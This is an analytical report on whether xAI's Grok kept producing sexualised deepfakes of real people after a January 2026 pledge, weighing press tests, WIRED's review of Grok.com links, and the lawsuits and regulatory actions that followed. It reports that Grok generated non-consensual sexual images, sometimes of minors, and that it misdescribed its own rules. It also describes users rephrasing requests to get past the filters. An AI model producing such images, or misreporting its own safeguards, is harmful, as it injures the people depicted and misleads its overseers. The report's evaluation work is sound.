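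The researchers gave no dates for the images either. WIRED and AI Forensics had reported on 7 January that people were using Grok.com to make explicit pornography, so some of what the researchers saw on 19 January probably predated the pledge. AI Forensics wrote that, as of 20 January, people could still use Grok to generate sexualised images of individuals, but it described no test. The Reuters test is better evidence on that point, because the reporters made the pictures themselves and knew when.

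Desmarais got a different result in *Elon Musk’s Grok still being used to generate explicit images*, a Euronews article about the review. Grok refused a request for a sexual image on 20 January and told the outlet that xAI had blocked revealing pictures of real people and that users could not "reliably" get naked or half-naked images. A filter that fails most of the time could still refuse one request, and Grok's explanations of its own rules have been unreliable before. xAI replied to Euronews's questions with the same automated message about "legacy media" that Reuters received.

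### Altered clothing on X in the spring

By mid-April, NBC News had documented dozens of sexual images and videos of real people that users had posted publicly on X over the previous month. The National Center on Sexual Exploitation (NCOSE, 2026), an American campaign group that wants xAI to stop Grok from generating any sexual content, quoted NBC's findings in a statement on 15 April. According to the quoted passage, Grok had edited pictures of women, many of them pop stars or actors, to put them in more revealing clothes, such as towels, sports bras and skintight costumes. The technology site 9to5Mac, citing NBC's article, reported that the volume of such images had dropped significantly since January, but that some users could still get around the restrictions.

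The quoted examples of clothing from NBC's article do not include bikinis. In January the New York Times found that Grok largely refused to put women in bikinis but still put them in leotards and one-piece swimsuits. xAI seems to have blocked the best-known request, after which some users moved on to clothes that the filter did not catch. A filter that recognised any attempt to make someone's clothing skimpier would have stopped the towels too. It is not clear whether xAI improved its detection of clothing requests before or after NBC's article.

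These pictures broke the January pledge only if the @Grok account made them, and neither NCOSE nor 9to5Mac says whether it did. If it did, a towel comes very close to the "revealing clothing" that X had promised to block, while a sports bra is more debatable.

The pictures NBC found are easier to date than the conversations on Grok.com. A picture posted by the @Grok account was made on the date of the post. A user could have kept a picture since December before uploading it, but few people would wait three months to post one. NBC therefore had fairly good grounds for concluding that Grok "continues to generate" such images, as 9to5Mac quotes it.

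NBC found dozens of images, and the real total must have been higher. Even so, a rough calculation suggests how far the problem on X had shrunk. If NBC found 50 images and missed 999 out of every 1,000, the true total would have been 50,000 in a month, or about 1,700 a day. The Center for Countering Digital Hate's estimate for the surge averages about 273,000 a day. The two groups used different definitions, and NBC may have missed an even larger share, but its findings are consistent with a fall of over 99 per cent.

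### Deepfakes on Grok.com in June

WIRED published its investigation on 11 June, the same day as the Canadian findings. This account of it relies on other outlets' reports, mainly from IBTimes UK and a Russian-language article, *xAI обещала остановить дипфейки со знаменитостями в Grok Imagine* (Antipov, 2026).

WIRED reviewed hundreds of public links to Grok Imagine creations on Grok.com. Dozens led to sexualised images and videos, some showing celebrities and a member of the US Congress. The material included full nudity, sexual acts and scenes of women held captive. Some of it was animated or obviously artificial, and some was photorealistic. Users had also posted some of the links on X, a few only days earlier.

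One video on X showed Ashley St. Clair, who has a child with Musk, dancing in a bikini. She had sued xAI in January over earlier deepfakes of her, so the company had known for five months that people were using Grok to target her. Her face would have been an obvious one to look for if xAI were checking stored files for particular people.

IBTimes UK and Clubic's *Malgré ses promesses, Grok continue d’héberger des deepfakes sexuels non consentis* (2026) both report dozens of non-consensual deepfakes. But WIRED wrote, in a sentence quoted by Social Media Today, that dozens of links led to sexualised material "including those created without the subject's consent", so on that wording only some of the material was non-consensual. WIRED also found fully explicit videos of women who appeared to be invented, and these presumably count towards the dozens. The number of deepfakes of real women could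 therefore have been well below the number of sexualised links.

More of the women may have been real than WIRED could tell. A reporter can recognise a famous singer or politician, but cannot easily tell whether an unfamiliar woman in a video is real. In AI Forensics' first sample of the @Grok account's pictures, only 6 per cent showed public figures. If Grok.com was at all similar, some of the women who seemed invented may have been private individuals, such as classmates or colleagues of the users. The women WIRED could identify are also the ones best placed to complain, because they have lawyers and press officers.

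The figure of 15,000 images in two hours is from 31 December 2025, at the height of the surge. Some summaries of the June investigation include it, but it is unrelated to the links that WIRED reviewed that month.

### Rates and dates

WIRED's numbers are too vague to give a precise rate. If "hundreds" means 200 to 999 and "dozens" means 24 to 99, between 2 and 50 per cent of the links led to sexualised content. Even a precise share would apply only to the links WIRED opened, and nobody outside xAI knows how the creations that users share compare with the rest. IBTimes UK reasonably treats the findings as only a glimpse of what people make in private, but the private material could be milder or more extreme than what they share.

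The January and June findings cannot be compared to tell whether Grok improved. In January, AI Forensics found sexual material in nearly all of its 2,000 conversations, while in June, WIRED found it in dozens of its several hundred links. The much lower share in June might only reflect differences in how the researchers and the reporters found their links.

Dating the pictures is harder, because Grok.com did not display when users made them. Grok Imagine came out in July 2025, so the pictures could have been up to eleven months old, and only the last five of those months came after the pledge. A post on X that links to a picture shows the latest date on which the user could have made it, but not the earliest. Proving that Grok made a particular deepfake after January would require evidence such as a source photograph first published in March, or xAI's records, which presumably contain the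 exact time.

Some of the material was probably recent, though WIRED's links alone do not establish this. People tend to share pictures soon after making them, and users were still posting the links in June. NBC had also found what looked like new images on X in March and April.

Several outlets nonetheless reported the investigation as proof that Grok was still generating deepfakes. Social Media Today wrote that WIRED had found Grok "still generating deepfake nudes", then quoted the sentence about hosted links. *Investigação mostra que IA de Elon Musk continua a gerar nudes falsos* (Salvatico, 2026) also refers to generating in its title, although the article says that Grok.com was keeping explicit content publicly accessible. Clubic was more careful and wrote in its headline that Grok continued to host deepfakes. Imran Ahmed, the head of the Center for Countering Digital Hate, was also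 more careful, commenting in IBTimes UK that explicit content appeared to be "still being hosted on Grok and shared on X".

### How the finds fit the pledge and the rules

Hosting an old deepfake on Grok.com did not break the January pledge, which did not include a promise to search that site. But hosting one is harder to reconcile with the companies' rules for users, which apply to pictures of any age.

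| Material | January pledge | Companies' own rules |
|---|---|---|
| Pictures on X with women's clothes altered, from NBC's review | A breach if the @Grok account made them and the clothes count as revealing | X stated in April that it prohibits using its tools to undress real people |
| Explicit deepfakes on Grok.com, from WIRED's | No clause applies | xAI has banned pornographic likenesses of people since January 2025 |
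| Posts on X that link to such deepfakes, from WIRED's | The removal clause applies, at least to nudity | X removed them as violations |
| Explicit videos of apparently invented women on Grok.com, from WIRED's | No clause applies | xAI permits some sexual content with imaginary adults |

xAI's ban on pornographic likenesses is older than Grok Imagine. Every explicit deepfake of a real person that WIRED found on Grok.com therefore broke xAI's policy on the day the user made it, whether that was in August 2025 or in May 2026. xAI did not need the January pledge, or any new rule, to delete it.

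The posts on X are the clearest failure to keep the pledge. X had written that it removes non-consensual nudity, and it took the posts down for breaking its rules after WIRED asked about them. A few had been up for only days, which is not long for a site of X's size. In January, X gave no deadline for removals, so nobody can say exactly how late it was.

### Removals after WIRED's questions

xAI and X did not reply to WIRED's questions about the material. Soon afterwards, according to IBTimes UK, the images and videos disappeared from Grok.com and X took down the posts. Antipov reports more cautiously that some of the Grok.com pages stopped opening. If some stayed up, xAI may have judged that they broke no rule, which would be possible for the invented women, or it may simply have missed them.

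The company may not have deleted a file even if its page no longer opens. In January, some pictures remained after their posts on X were deleted, and neither outlet reports that anyone checked for this in June. Deleting the files would not remove copies that other users had already downloaded.

Both companies told the Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada that they take immediate action when such content "comes to their attention", and the quick removal is consistent with that. In this case, the content came to their attention because WIRED asked about it. WIRED's reporters could open only public links, but xAI stores the files and could presumably have searched all of them. xAI also had text to search, since the user's request was visible for at least some of the items (IBTimes UK quotes from one).

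By then xAI had told the Canadian investigators about its further proactive checks, on top of the earlier sweeps. According to Clubic, the deepfakes were still accessible in the week that the investigators published their report. It remains unclear whether the checks covered Grok.com. If they did, xAI's classifiers may have missed the material, or xAI may have found it and been slow to act. Explicit pictures of some very well-known women stayed up until WIRED's reporters asked about them, but the pages then went down quickly, so slowness seems the less likely reason.

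This should have been one of the easier searches, because software can detect nudity in a finished picture fairly well, and famous people's faces are easier to match than those of private individuals. But xAI allows nude pictures of invented adults, so it has to work out whether the person is real before deleting a picture.

AI Forensics argued in January that a chatbot needs two kinds of moderation. A social network mostly removes things after users have posted them, but a chatbot's developer also has to prevent harmful output in advance, through training and filters. xAI has to do both with Grok.com, because it makes the pictures and also stores them. Its public statements have been almost entirely about prevention. The latest, quoted by Harrison Dupré, was issued in November in response to the suits by Oregon and Virginia. In it, X described Grok Imagine's protections as "designed to refuse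 any request to generate explicit images of minors or real people". Nothing in the quoted passages deals with pictures that Grok has already made.

Links from X to Grok.com can also weaken X's own defences. According to AI Forensics, X checks media against digital fingerprints from StopNCII.org, a service for blocking known intimate images. But X needs a file to check, and a user who posts a link to Grok.com has not uploaded the picture to X. X might still check the preview that appears with a link, though neither company seems to have said so. Antipov summarises the views of lawyers and specialists in digital abuse, who consider the combination of image generator and social network especially dangerous. Making and spreading such pictures once took separate tools and websites and at least some skill, but a user can now do both in a few minutes with products from Musk's companies.

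### Other companies' tools

WIRED also tested rival tools with requests that had worked on Grok. OpenAI's ChatGPT, Meta AI and Anthropic's Claude rejected them as inappropriate, according to IBTimes UK. Google's Gemini rejected one but accepted another, producing a picture of a celebrity in one of the captivity scenes. Google declined to comment.

WIRED chose only requests that had already got past Grok's filters, so the comparison was bound to make Grok look worst. Grok's failure rate on this set was 100 per cent before the comparison began, and any request that Gemini would accept but Grok would refuse was excluded. A fairer test would collect successful requests from users of each tool and try all of them on every tool.

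Still, the result is probably right about the general order, since Gemini and the other rivals had also refused the requests that the Reuters reporters wrote themselves. But those requests were openly abusive, whereas many of the users in WIRED's sample had avoided explicit words. Requests like theirs are harder for a filter to catch, and Gemini's lapse in June suggests that Google's filter sometimes misses them too.

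*Grok'd*, the Centre for Information Resilience's analysis of the January abuse, drew a similar comparison. It noted that ChatGPT filters unsafe requests before generating anything, and that Nano Banana, Google's image tool, prohibits sexually explicit content. People had abused both "far less visibly" than Grok, which the Centre took as a sign that even basic safeguards can work. Some of the difference may lie in how easily outsiders can see the abuse, since neither ChatGPT nor Nano Banana replies to strangers' photographs in public threads on X. The refusals that Reuters and WIRED recorded suggest that visibility does not explain the whole difference.

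Social Media Today partly defends xAI on the grounds that users can phrase the same request in endless ways, so it may be impossible to block every route to a forbidden picture. This defence is weak because xAI also filters finished pictures, and it does not excuse leaving the picture on a public page afterwards.

### Signs that the filters had tightened

The article in Social Media Today also suggests that xAI only restricted who could use the image generator and left the safeguards as they were. Antipov goes further in the headline, saying that xAI had not even tried. The evidence from WIRED's investigation does not support this. Researchers told the magazine that the filters xAI had added since January appeared to have reduced "nudification" of real people, and that fewer such images had been appearing on X in recent months. Antipov also reports these findings further down and concludes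 that the restrictions had reduced the problem without eliminating it.

Users on Reddit and on forums for people who make deepfakes with Musk's tools also complained about Grok's stricter moderation, according to IBTimes UK. Their complaints are useful evidence that the moderation had tightened, because they had tried to make such pictures with Grok, had failed at least some of the time, and had no wish to make xAI look good. Unlike the counts from January, the complaints may also reflect what was happening in private conversations, which outsiders can't see.

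But the people on these forums are the most likely to keep trying. Clubic reported that guides to getting around Grok's restrictions were circulating publicly in June, and NBC found in April that a subset of users could still get around them. In late December, by contrast, AI Forensics had found that simple, direct requests were enough. Tighter filters probably put off casual users more than committed ones.

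Henry Ajder, an expert who has followed explicit deepfakes for nearly a decade, said that X and xAI might have made some changes after the January backlash, but that they had still not brought Grok up to the standard of other mainstream tools.

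## What lawsuits and other regulators say about the safeguards

Grok's images have also led to lawsuits, official letters and investigations, but most of these are weaker evidence about the safeguards than they may seem. A complaint, the document that starts a lawsuit, sets out what one side hopes to prove before the defendant has answered. A regulator that opens an investigation is only saying that it suspects a problem. The evidence is stronger once a court or regulator has heard both sides and decided, as Canada's Privacy Commissioner did, or once a company has had to hand over its records and the other side has tested them.

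The suits that Oregon and Virginia filed in November 2026 draw heavily on news outlets' investigations, according to *States sue Musk companies over flood of sexualized images* (Rankin, 2026). This also makes it easy to count the same evidence twice, once in a reporter's test of Grok and again in a suit that cites it.

| Date (2026) | Step | What it amounts to |
|---|---|---|
| January | Ofcom's investigation of X | Suspicion |
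| 16 January | California's cease-and-desist letter to xAI | Demand, resting on allegations |
| 26 January | European Commission's investigation of X | Suspicion |
| Early 2026 | Letter to xAI from 35 attorneys general | Demands, with one concession |
| January and later | Suits by Ashley St. Clair, by three teenagers in Tennessee and by others | Allegations |
| March | Baltimore's suit | Allegations |
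| July | xAI's suit against a Grok user | Allegations, by xAI |
| 23 November | Suits by Oregon and Virginia | Allegations |
| 23 November | X's reply to the two states | Untested claims by the company |

### Regulators in the US, Britain and the EU

Two days after the January pledge, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sent xAI a cease-and-desist letter, a demand that usually carries the threat of a lawsuit and doesn't need a judge's approval. According to the California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Sends Cease and Desist Letter to xAI* (2026), Bonta told the company to act immediately to stop people creating and distributing non-consensual intimate images (NCII) and child sexual abuse material (CSAM), and asserted that its practices violated California's civil laws. The pledge had evidently not satisfied him, but two days was hardly long enough to test the new filters,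 and he may have been responding mainly to the December images.

*Virginia and Oregon sue Musk’s SpaceX over Grok’s sexual deepfakes* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes the two suits as the first by US states over the issue, so California does not seem to have sued by late November.

The letter from 35 attorneys general is more useful because they specified what xAI should do. The D.C. Attorney General's *Attorney General Schwalb Demands That X Stop Flood of Nonconsensual, Sexually Explicit* lists four demands: that xAI make Grok incapable of creating NCII or CSAM, eliminate the material it had already produced, act against users who had generated illegal content, and let all X users control whether Grok can edit what they post. X had already promised to act against users. The pledge did not include a way for people to stop Grok from using their photographs, or a promise to remove old material from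 Grok.com. If xAI had met the demand about existing material, any deepfakes older than the letter would have been gone from Grok.com before WIRED looked there in June.

According to Caribbean Life's *AG James targets xAI over troubling Grok content*, the attorneys general wanted, at a minimum, an easy way for people to stop the @Grok account from replying to their posts or editing their images at someone else's request. This would be more reliable than a filter in one respect, because it would only have to check whose post a picture came from, not whether the request was sexual. It would not help once someone had saved the picture and uploaded it to Grok.com.

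The attorneys general conceded that xAI's recent measures appeared to have reduced the number of abusive images, according to the Pennsylvania Attorney General. This concession is more credible than their accusations because they had no reason to flatter xAI. However, they may have been relying on the same public counts as everyone else. They still wanted assurances that the safeguards were effective, durable and consistently enforced. X had given no such assurances in January.

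They also urged xAI to honour people's requests to remove such images, which a federal law, the Take It Down Act, would require from May 2026. Removal on request helps victims who know about an image, but it is less useful to someone whose picture is at an unlisted link on Grok.com, because she is unlikely to find it.

After the pledge, Ofcom kept its formal investigation of X open, and the European Commission opened its own under the Digital Services Act on 26 January. Neither step is a finding that the safeguards failed. It is unclear how close either regulator was to a decision by early December 2026. The Commission's case is likely to reveal more about Grok on X than about Standalone Grok, which the Act did not cover in January, according to AI Forensics.

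### The private suits and Baltimore

Ashley St. Clair alleges in her lawsuit that Grok kept making deepfakes of her at users' request after she had publicly told it that she did not consent, according to CNN. She also alleges that users found photographs of her at 14, fully clothed, and that Grok complied when they asked it to undress her.

A court should be able to check these allegations fairly easily, since St. Clair and at least some of the users apparently made their requests in public posts. The first allegation is also plausible because Grok often ignored a plain statement that the person objected in the Reuters test. But telling Grok about an objection does not by itself inform anyone at xAI, and a chatbot does not normally carry an objection from one user's conversation into another's unless its developer has built a way to record it. The allegation is therefore better evidence that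 xAI lacked such a system than that anyone at the company knew about her case at the time.

In January, Musk said he knew of no "naked" images of minors from Grok. If the allegation about the childhood photographs is true and the resulting picture was nude, Grok had made at least one such image, whether or not Musk knew. A picture of her in underwear or swimwear would not contradict his statement, which covered only "naked" images.

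xAI in turn sued St. Clair in Texas for $75,000. It argued that by accepting its terms of service she had agreed to bring any dispute only in the courts of Tarrant County. That is an argument about where to hold the case and has no bearing on whether the safeguards worked.

Three teenagers with no public profile brought the Tennessee suit. Harrison Dupré reports that abusers had used yearbook and homecoming photographs to make illegal sexual material of one of them, which then spread online. Lieff Cabraser's *Mark P. Chalos Featured on FOX13 Memphis* (2026) describes what is probably the same case, a class action for victims who are minors. The law firm alleges that xAI knowingly designed, marketed and profited from an image generator that people used to make and distribute such material.

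The plaintiffs will find "knowingly" the hardest part to prove. The files may show that Grok made the images, but the plaintiffs will probably need xAI's internal records to show what the company knew. xAI's privacy assessment supports only the weaker claim that the company knew such misuse was possible. For the case to count as evidence about the January pledge, the plaintiffs would also have to show when the abusers made the images and with which version of Grok.

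Another class action, filed in a federal court in California on 23 January, is based on a similar legal theory. The plaintiffs allege that xAI knew the danger to women and girls and chose to profit from the demand for humiliating images when it could have added safeguards, according to Bloomberg Government's *Grok Maker xAI Faces Non-Consensual Sexual Deepfake Class Suit* (2026).

Baltimore took a different approach when it sued on 24 March, alleging that xAI broke the city's consumer protection law by promoting Grok as a safe, general-purpose assistant for everyday people (Insurance Journal, 2026). Its complaint asked for civil penalties for each violation, an order to stop the deceptive practices, and the return of money (City of Baltimore, 2026). Consumer law lets the city concentrate on whether xAI described its product truthfully, without having to settle whether the user or xAI is responsible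 for a particular image. Oregon and Virginia adopted the same approach eight months later.

### What Oregon and Virginia allege

Dan Rayfield of Oregon and Jay Jones of Virginia, both Democrats, filed separate but coordinated suits against SpaceX, X Corp. and the two companies that used to carry the xAI name. The suits differ mainly in their legal claims and penalties, according to Silverman (2026), *Elon Musk’s SpaceX sued over allegations Grok made child sex abuse images*, and Popular AI (2026), *Two states are suing Musk's AI companies over Grok's image generation*.

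| | Oregon | Virginia |
|---|---|---|
| Court | Multnomah County Circuit Court | Circuit Court for the City of Richmond |
| Claims about statements | The companies misrepresented Grok's safety and did not disclose known, significant defects | The companies misrepresented their safeguards and how well they enforced them, and concealed risks |
| Claim about the product itself | Offering Grok without adequate safeguards was "unconscionable" | None |
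| Maximum penalty for each wilful violation | $25,000 | $2,500 |
| Other remedies | Permanent injunction, return of gains | Injunction, restitution for consumers, return of gains |

Oregon's claim about the product is the closest to the Canadian decision. It does not depend on X's public statements, so Oregon could win on it even if a court found them all accurate.

The size of the penalties depends on what the court counts as one violation. Oregon wants the court to count each misrepresentation, omission or unconscionable tactic separately. The maximum penalty for 40 violations would be $1 million, a very small sum for SpaceX. An injunction would probably matter more, because a judge, unlike Dufresne, could order changes to Grok.

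Virginia argues that Grok was lagging behind its rivals and that the companies removed standard safeguards to win users. Its attorney general, Jay Jones, wrote that weak safeguards were "not a failure but a feature" for them. In the Oregon Department of Justice's *Oregon Attorney General Rayfield and Virginia Attorney General Jay Jones Hold Grok* (2026), Rayfield similarly accuses SpaceX of having "knowingly designed a product without the obviously necessary safeguards".

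Judging by Rankin's account, Virginia's best evidence is the system prompt xAI published, since the company can hardly dispute its own text. According to the state, xAI told Grok to "assume good intent", advised it that some words for young people did not necessarily mean a minor, and placed few restrictions on sexual content. The instructions show that xAI chose permissive settings, but not why. A developer might also tell a chatbot to assume good intent to stop it refusing harmless questions. The system prompt is also only one of the layers of protection that xAI describes, alongside training and classifiers.

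The marketing evidence is mixed. Virginia points out that xAI advertised Grok from its 2023 launch as willing to answer "spicy questions" that other AI systems reject, but this is weak evidence about image safeguards because Grok could not make pictures until August 2024. Spicy mode is more relevant. Oregon alleges that it was part of an effort to make Grok stand out from competitors, and xAI plainly did offer sexual video as a feature. According to Stanciuc, the states describe the mode as turning existing photographs of people into sexual images. Silverman reports that Oregon describes it as animating AI-generated pictures, which fits the August 2025 tests better. If that description is right, spicy mode shows that xAI was selling sexual content, but is only indirect evidence that it was willing to let users undress real people.

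Virginia also alleges that the January paywall did not stop the abuse and "simply made that generation profitable". Subscriptions did bring in money, but the paywall excluded most of the people who had been making requests, and xAI says it introduced a filter the same day. A company seeking only to profit from the abuse would have had no reason to add one. The states' theory is more convincing for 2025, when xAI was releasing new image tools, than for the period after the pledge.

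Oregon alleges that Grok lacked four protections that it calls industry standard: adequate red-teaming before release (having people attack the system to find its weaknesses), adequate filtering of requests and outputs, independent evaluations, and effective monitoring of how users got round the restrictions. xAI has said that it filtered both requests and finished images before December, so the dispute over filtering will be about whether those filters were adequate. The allegations about red-teaming and outside evaluations are easier to settle, because they depend on whether the companies have reports from before July 2025.

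Oregon also cites the number of child exploitation reports that xAI and X Corp. sent to NCMEC, the American clearing house. It rose by 88 per cent, from 116,850 in December 2025 to 220,234 in January 2026. Taken alone, this is poor evidence about Grok, because many of the reports came from X Corp., which also reports material that has nothing to do with Grok. xAI told Senator Grassley that it had sent about 127,000 reports in 2026 up to 22 April. Even if it sent them all in January, X Corp. must have sent at least about 90,000 that month. The companies were also searching harder in January, which would have raised the number by itself.

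The claim in the suits that bears most directly on the January pledge is that the public was misled. Virginia calls X's January statements about the editing of real people's pictures "false, deceptive or misleading", and argues that users could still make such images through the standalone app and website. X could answer that it promised the editing block only for the @Grok account. On a literal reading, it never told the public that Standalone Grok was safe.

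That answer may not be enough, because the states argue, according to Popular AI, that the companies' assurances shaped what people could reasonably expect when they used Grok or posted photographs on X. Someone who read in January that Grok would no longer put real people in bikinis might well have felt safe posting a holiday picture, without knowing that a stranger could take it to Grok.com. If the court judges the pledge by the impression it gave, its narrow wording counts against X. If the court considers only the wording, Virginia will need to prove that the @Grok account itself kept making such edits, and there is less public evidence of that after mid-January.

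Rayfield accuses xAI of having "lied to our faces about non-existent safety measures", which goes further than the evidence. Oregon and other states conceded in the earlier letter that xAI's measures seemed to have reduced the number of images. He may have meant the safeguards before January, but if he meant the later ones, "unreliable" would be fairer than "non-existent".

Virginia's investigators also tested Grok themselves and got inconsistent results shortly before the filing, according to Popular AI. These results may be the most valuable evidence in either suit, because they date from autumn 2026 and don't come from the press. "Inconsistent" presumably means that Grok refused some requests and accepted others, as it had with reporters in January. To estimate how often the safeguards fail, a court would need to know how many requests the investigators made and to which version of Grok.

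### X's reply

X's Safety account responded on the day the states filed, and a spokesperson sent the same statement to Newsweek, which published most or all of it. X called the protection of children "non-negotiable". It wrote that sexual content involving minors, real or AI-generated, is abhorrent and has no place on X or in Grok, and said the same of explicit images of real people made without their consent.

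X then blamed users, writing that those who tried to make such material with Grok Imagine had deliberately violated its terms and worked "aggressively to circumvent our safeguards". It said that when some of them found ways to misuse the tool "earlier this year", the company promptly tightened protections designed to refuse any request for explicit images of minors or real people. It also said it keeps testing and adjusting these protections as abusers change tactics.

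X wrote that it runs classifiers on each request before Grok makes a picture and on each finished picture. It said it takes "appropriate measures" against people who try to defeat the safeguards, such as acting against their accounts and notifying law enforcement. X described attempts to create such material as a serious crime, called for the people responsible to be prosecuted to the fullest extent of the law, and promised to keep working with the authorities.

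The November statement is broader than the January pledge in that it covers all of Grok Imagine and makes no exception for any country. But it refers only to "explicit" images, whereas in January X had promised to stop edits that put real people in "revealing clothing" such as bikinis. Many people would not call the swimwear pictures of December explicit. X may not have intended to lower the standard, but nobody could use the November wording to hold it to the January one.

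The claim about classifiers is the most specific part, and xAI's records could confirm or refute it. It may well be true and still not mean much, since a classifier can check every picture and pass many that it should have stopped. Even a small failure rate matters at Grok's scale. Oregon, citing SpaceX filings, says about 117 million people use Grok's AI features each month. If one in a thousand of them got a single forbidden image past the filters each month, Grok would be making about 117,000 of them.

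X's description of its users may fit some of the later abuse, but it doesn't fit the simple, direct requests that worked in December or the openly abusive ones in the Reuters test. The claim of a "prompt" response is also doubtful, because 11 days passed before xAI's first block.

The reports to the authorities were also less useful than X implied. Citing data given to Congress, Oregon alleges that xAI sent more than 135,000 reports of suspected child exploitation, and that fewer than 13,500 of them initially contained enough information for investigators to act on. xAI later resubmitted some of them with more detail.

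### xAI's suit against a user and SpaceX's legal risk

In July 2026 xAI sued a user whom it accused of generating CSAM with Grok, which Harrison Dupré calls a first-of-its-kind step. The suit fits the companies' view that users are responsible, but to accuse someone of making illegal images with Grok, xAI has to accept that Grok made them and that its safeguards therefore failed at least once. This is stronger evidence than a similar allegation from someone suing xAI, because xAI gains nothing by admitting the failure. Whether the failure counts against the January measures depends on when the user made the images.

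According to Clubic, SpaceX's filing for its share sale put the legal risks linked to Grok at more than €460 million, or about $530 million. Clubic connects all of it to Grok, but companies often report their legal claims together, so some of the money may relate to disputes unrelated to sexual images. The figure also predates the suits by Oregon and Virginia, although SpaceX warned investors in October that Virginia was considering legal action.

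If SpaceX has set the sum aside, it thought it would probably have to pay, since US accounting rules require a provision when a loss is probable and the company can reasonably estimate it. The provision would not be an admission that the safeguards were inadequate. Companies settle claims they think they could win, and a provision made in 2026 could relate entirely to images from before the pledge.
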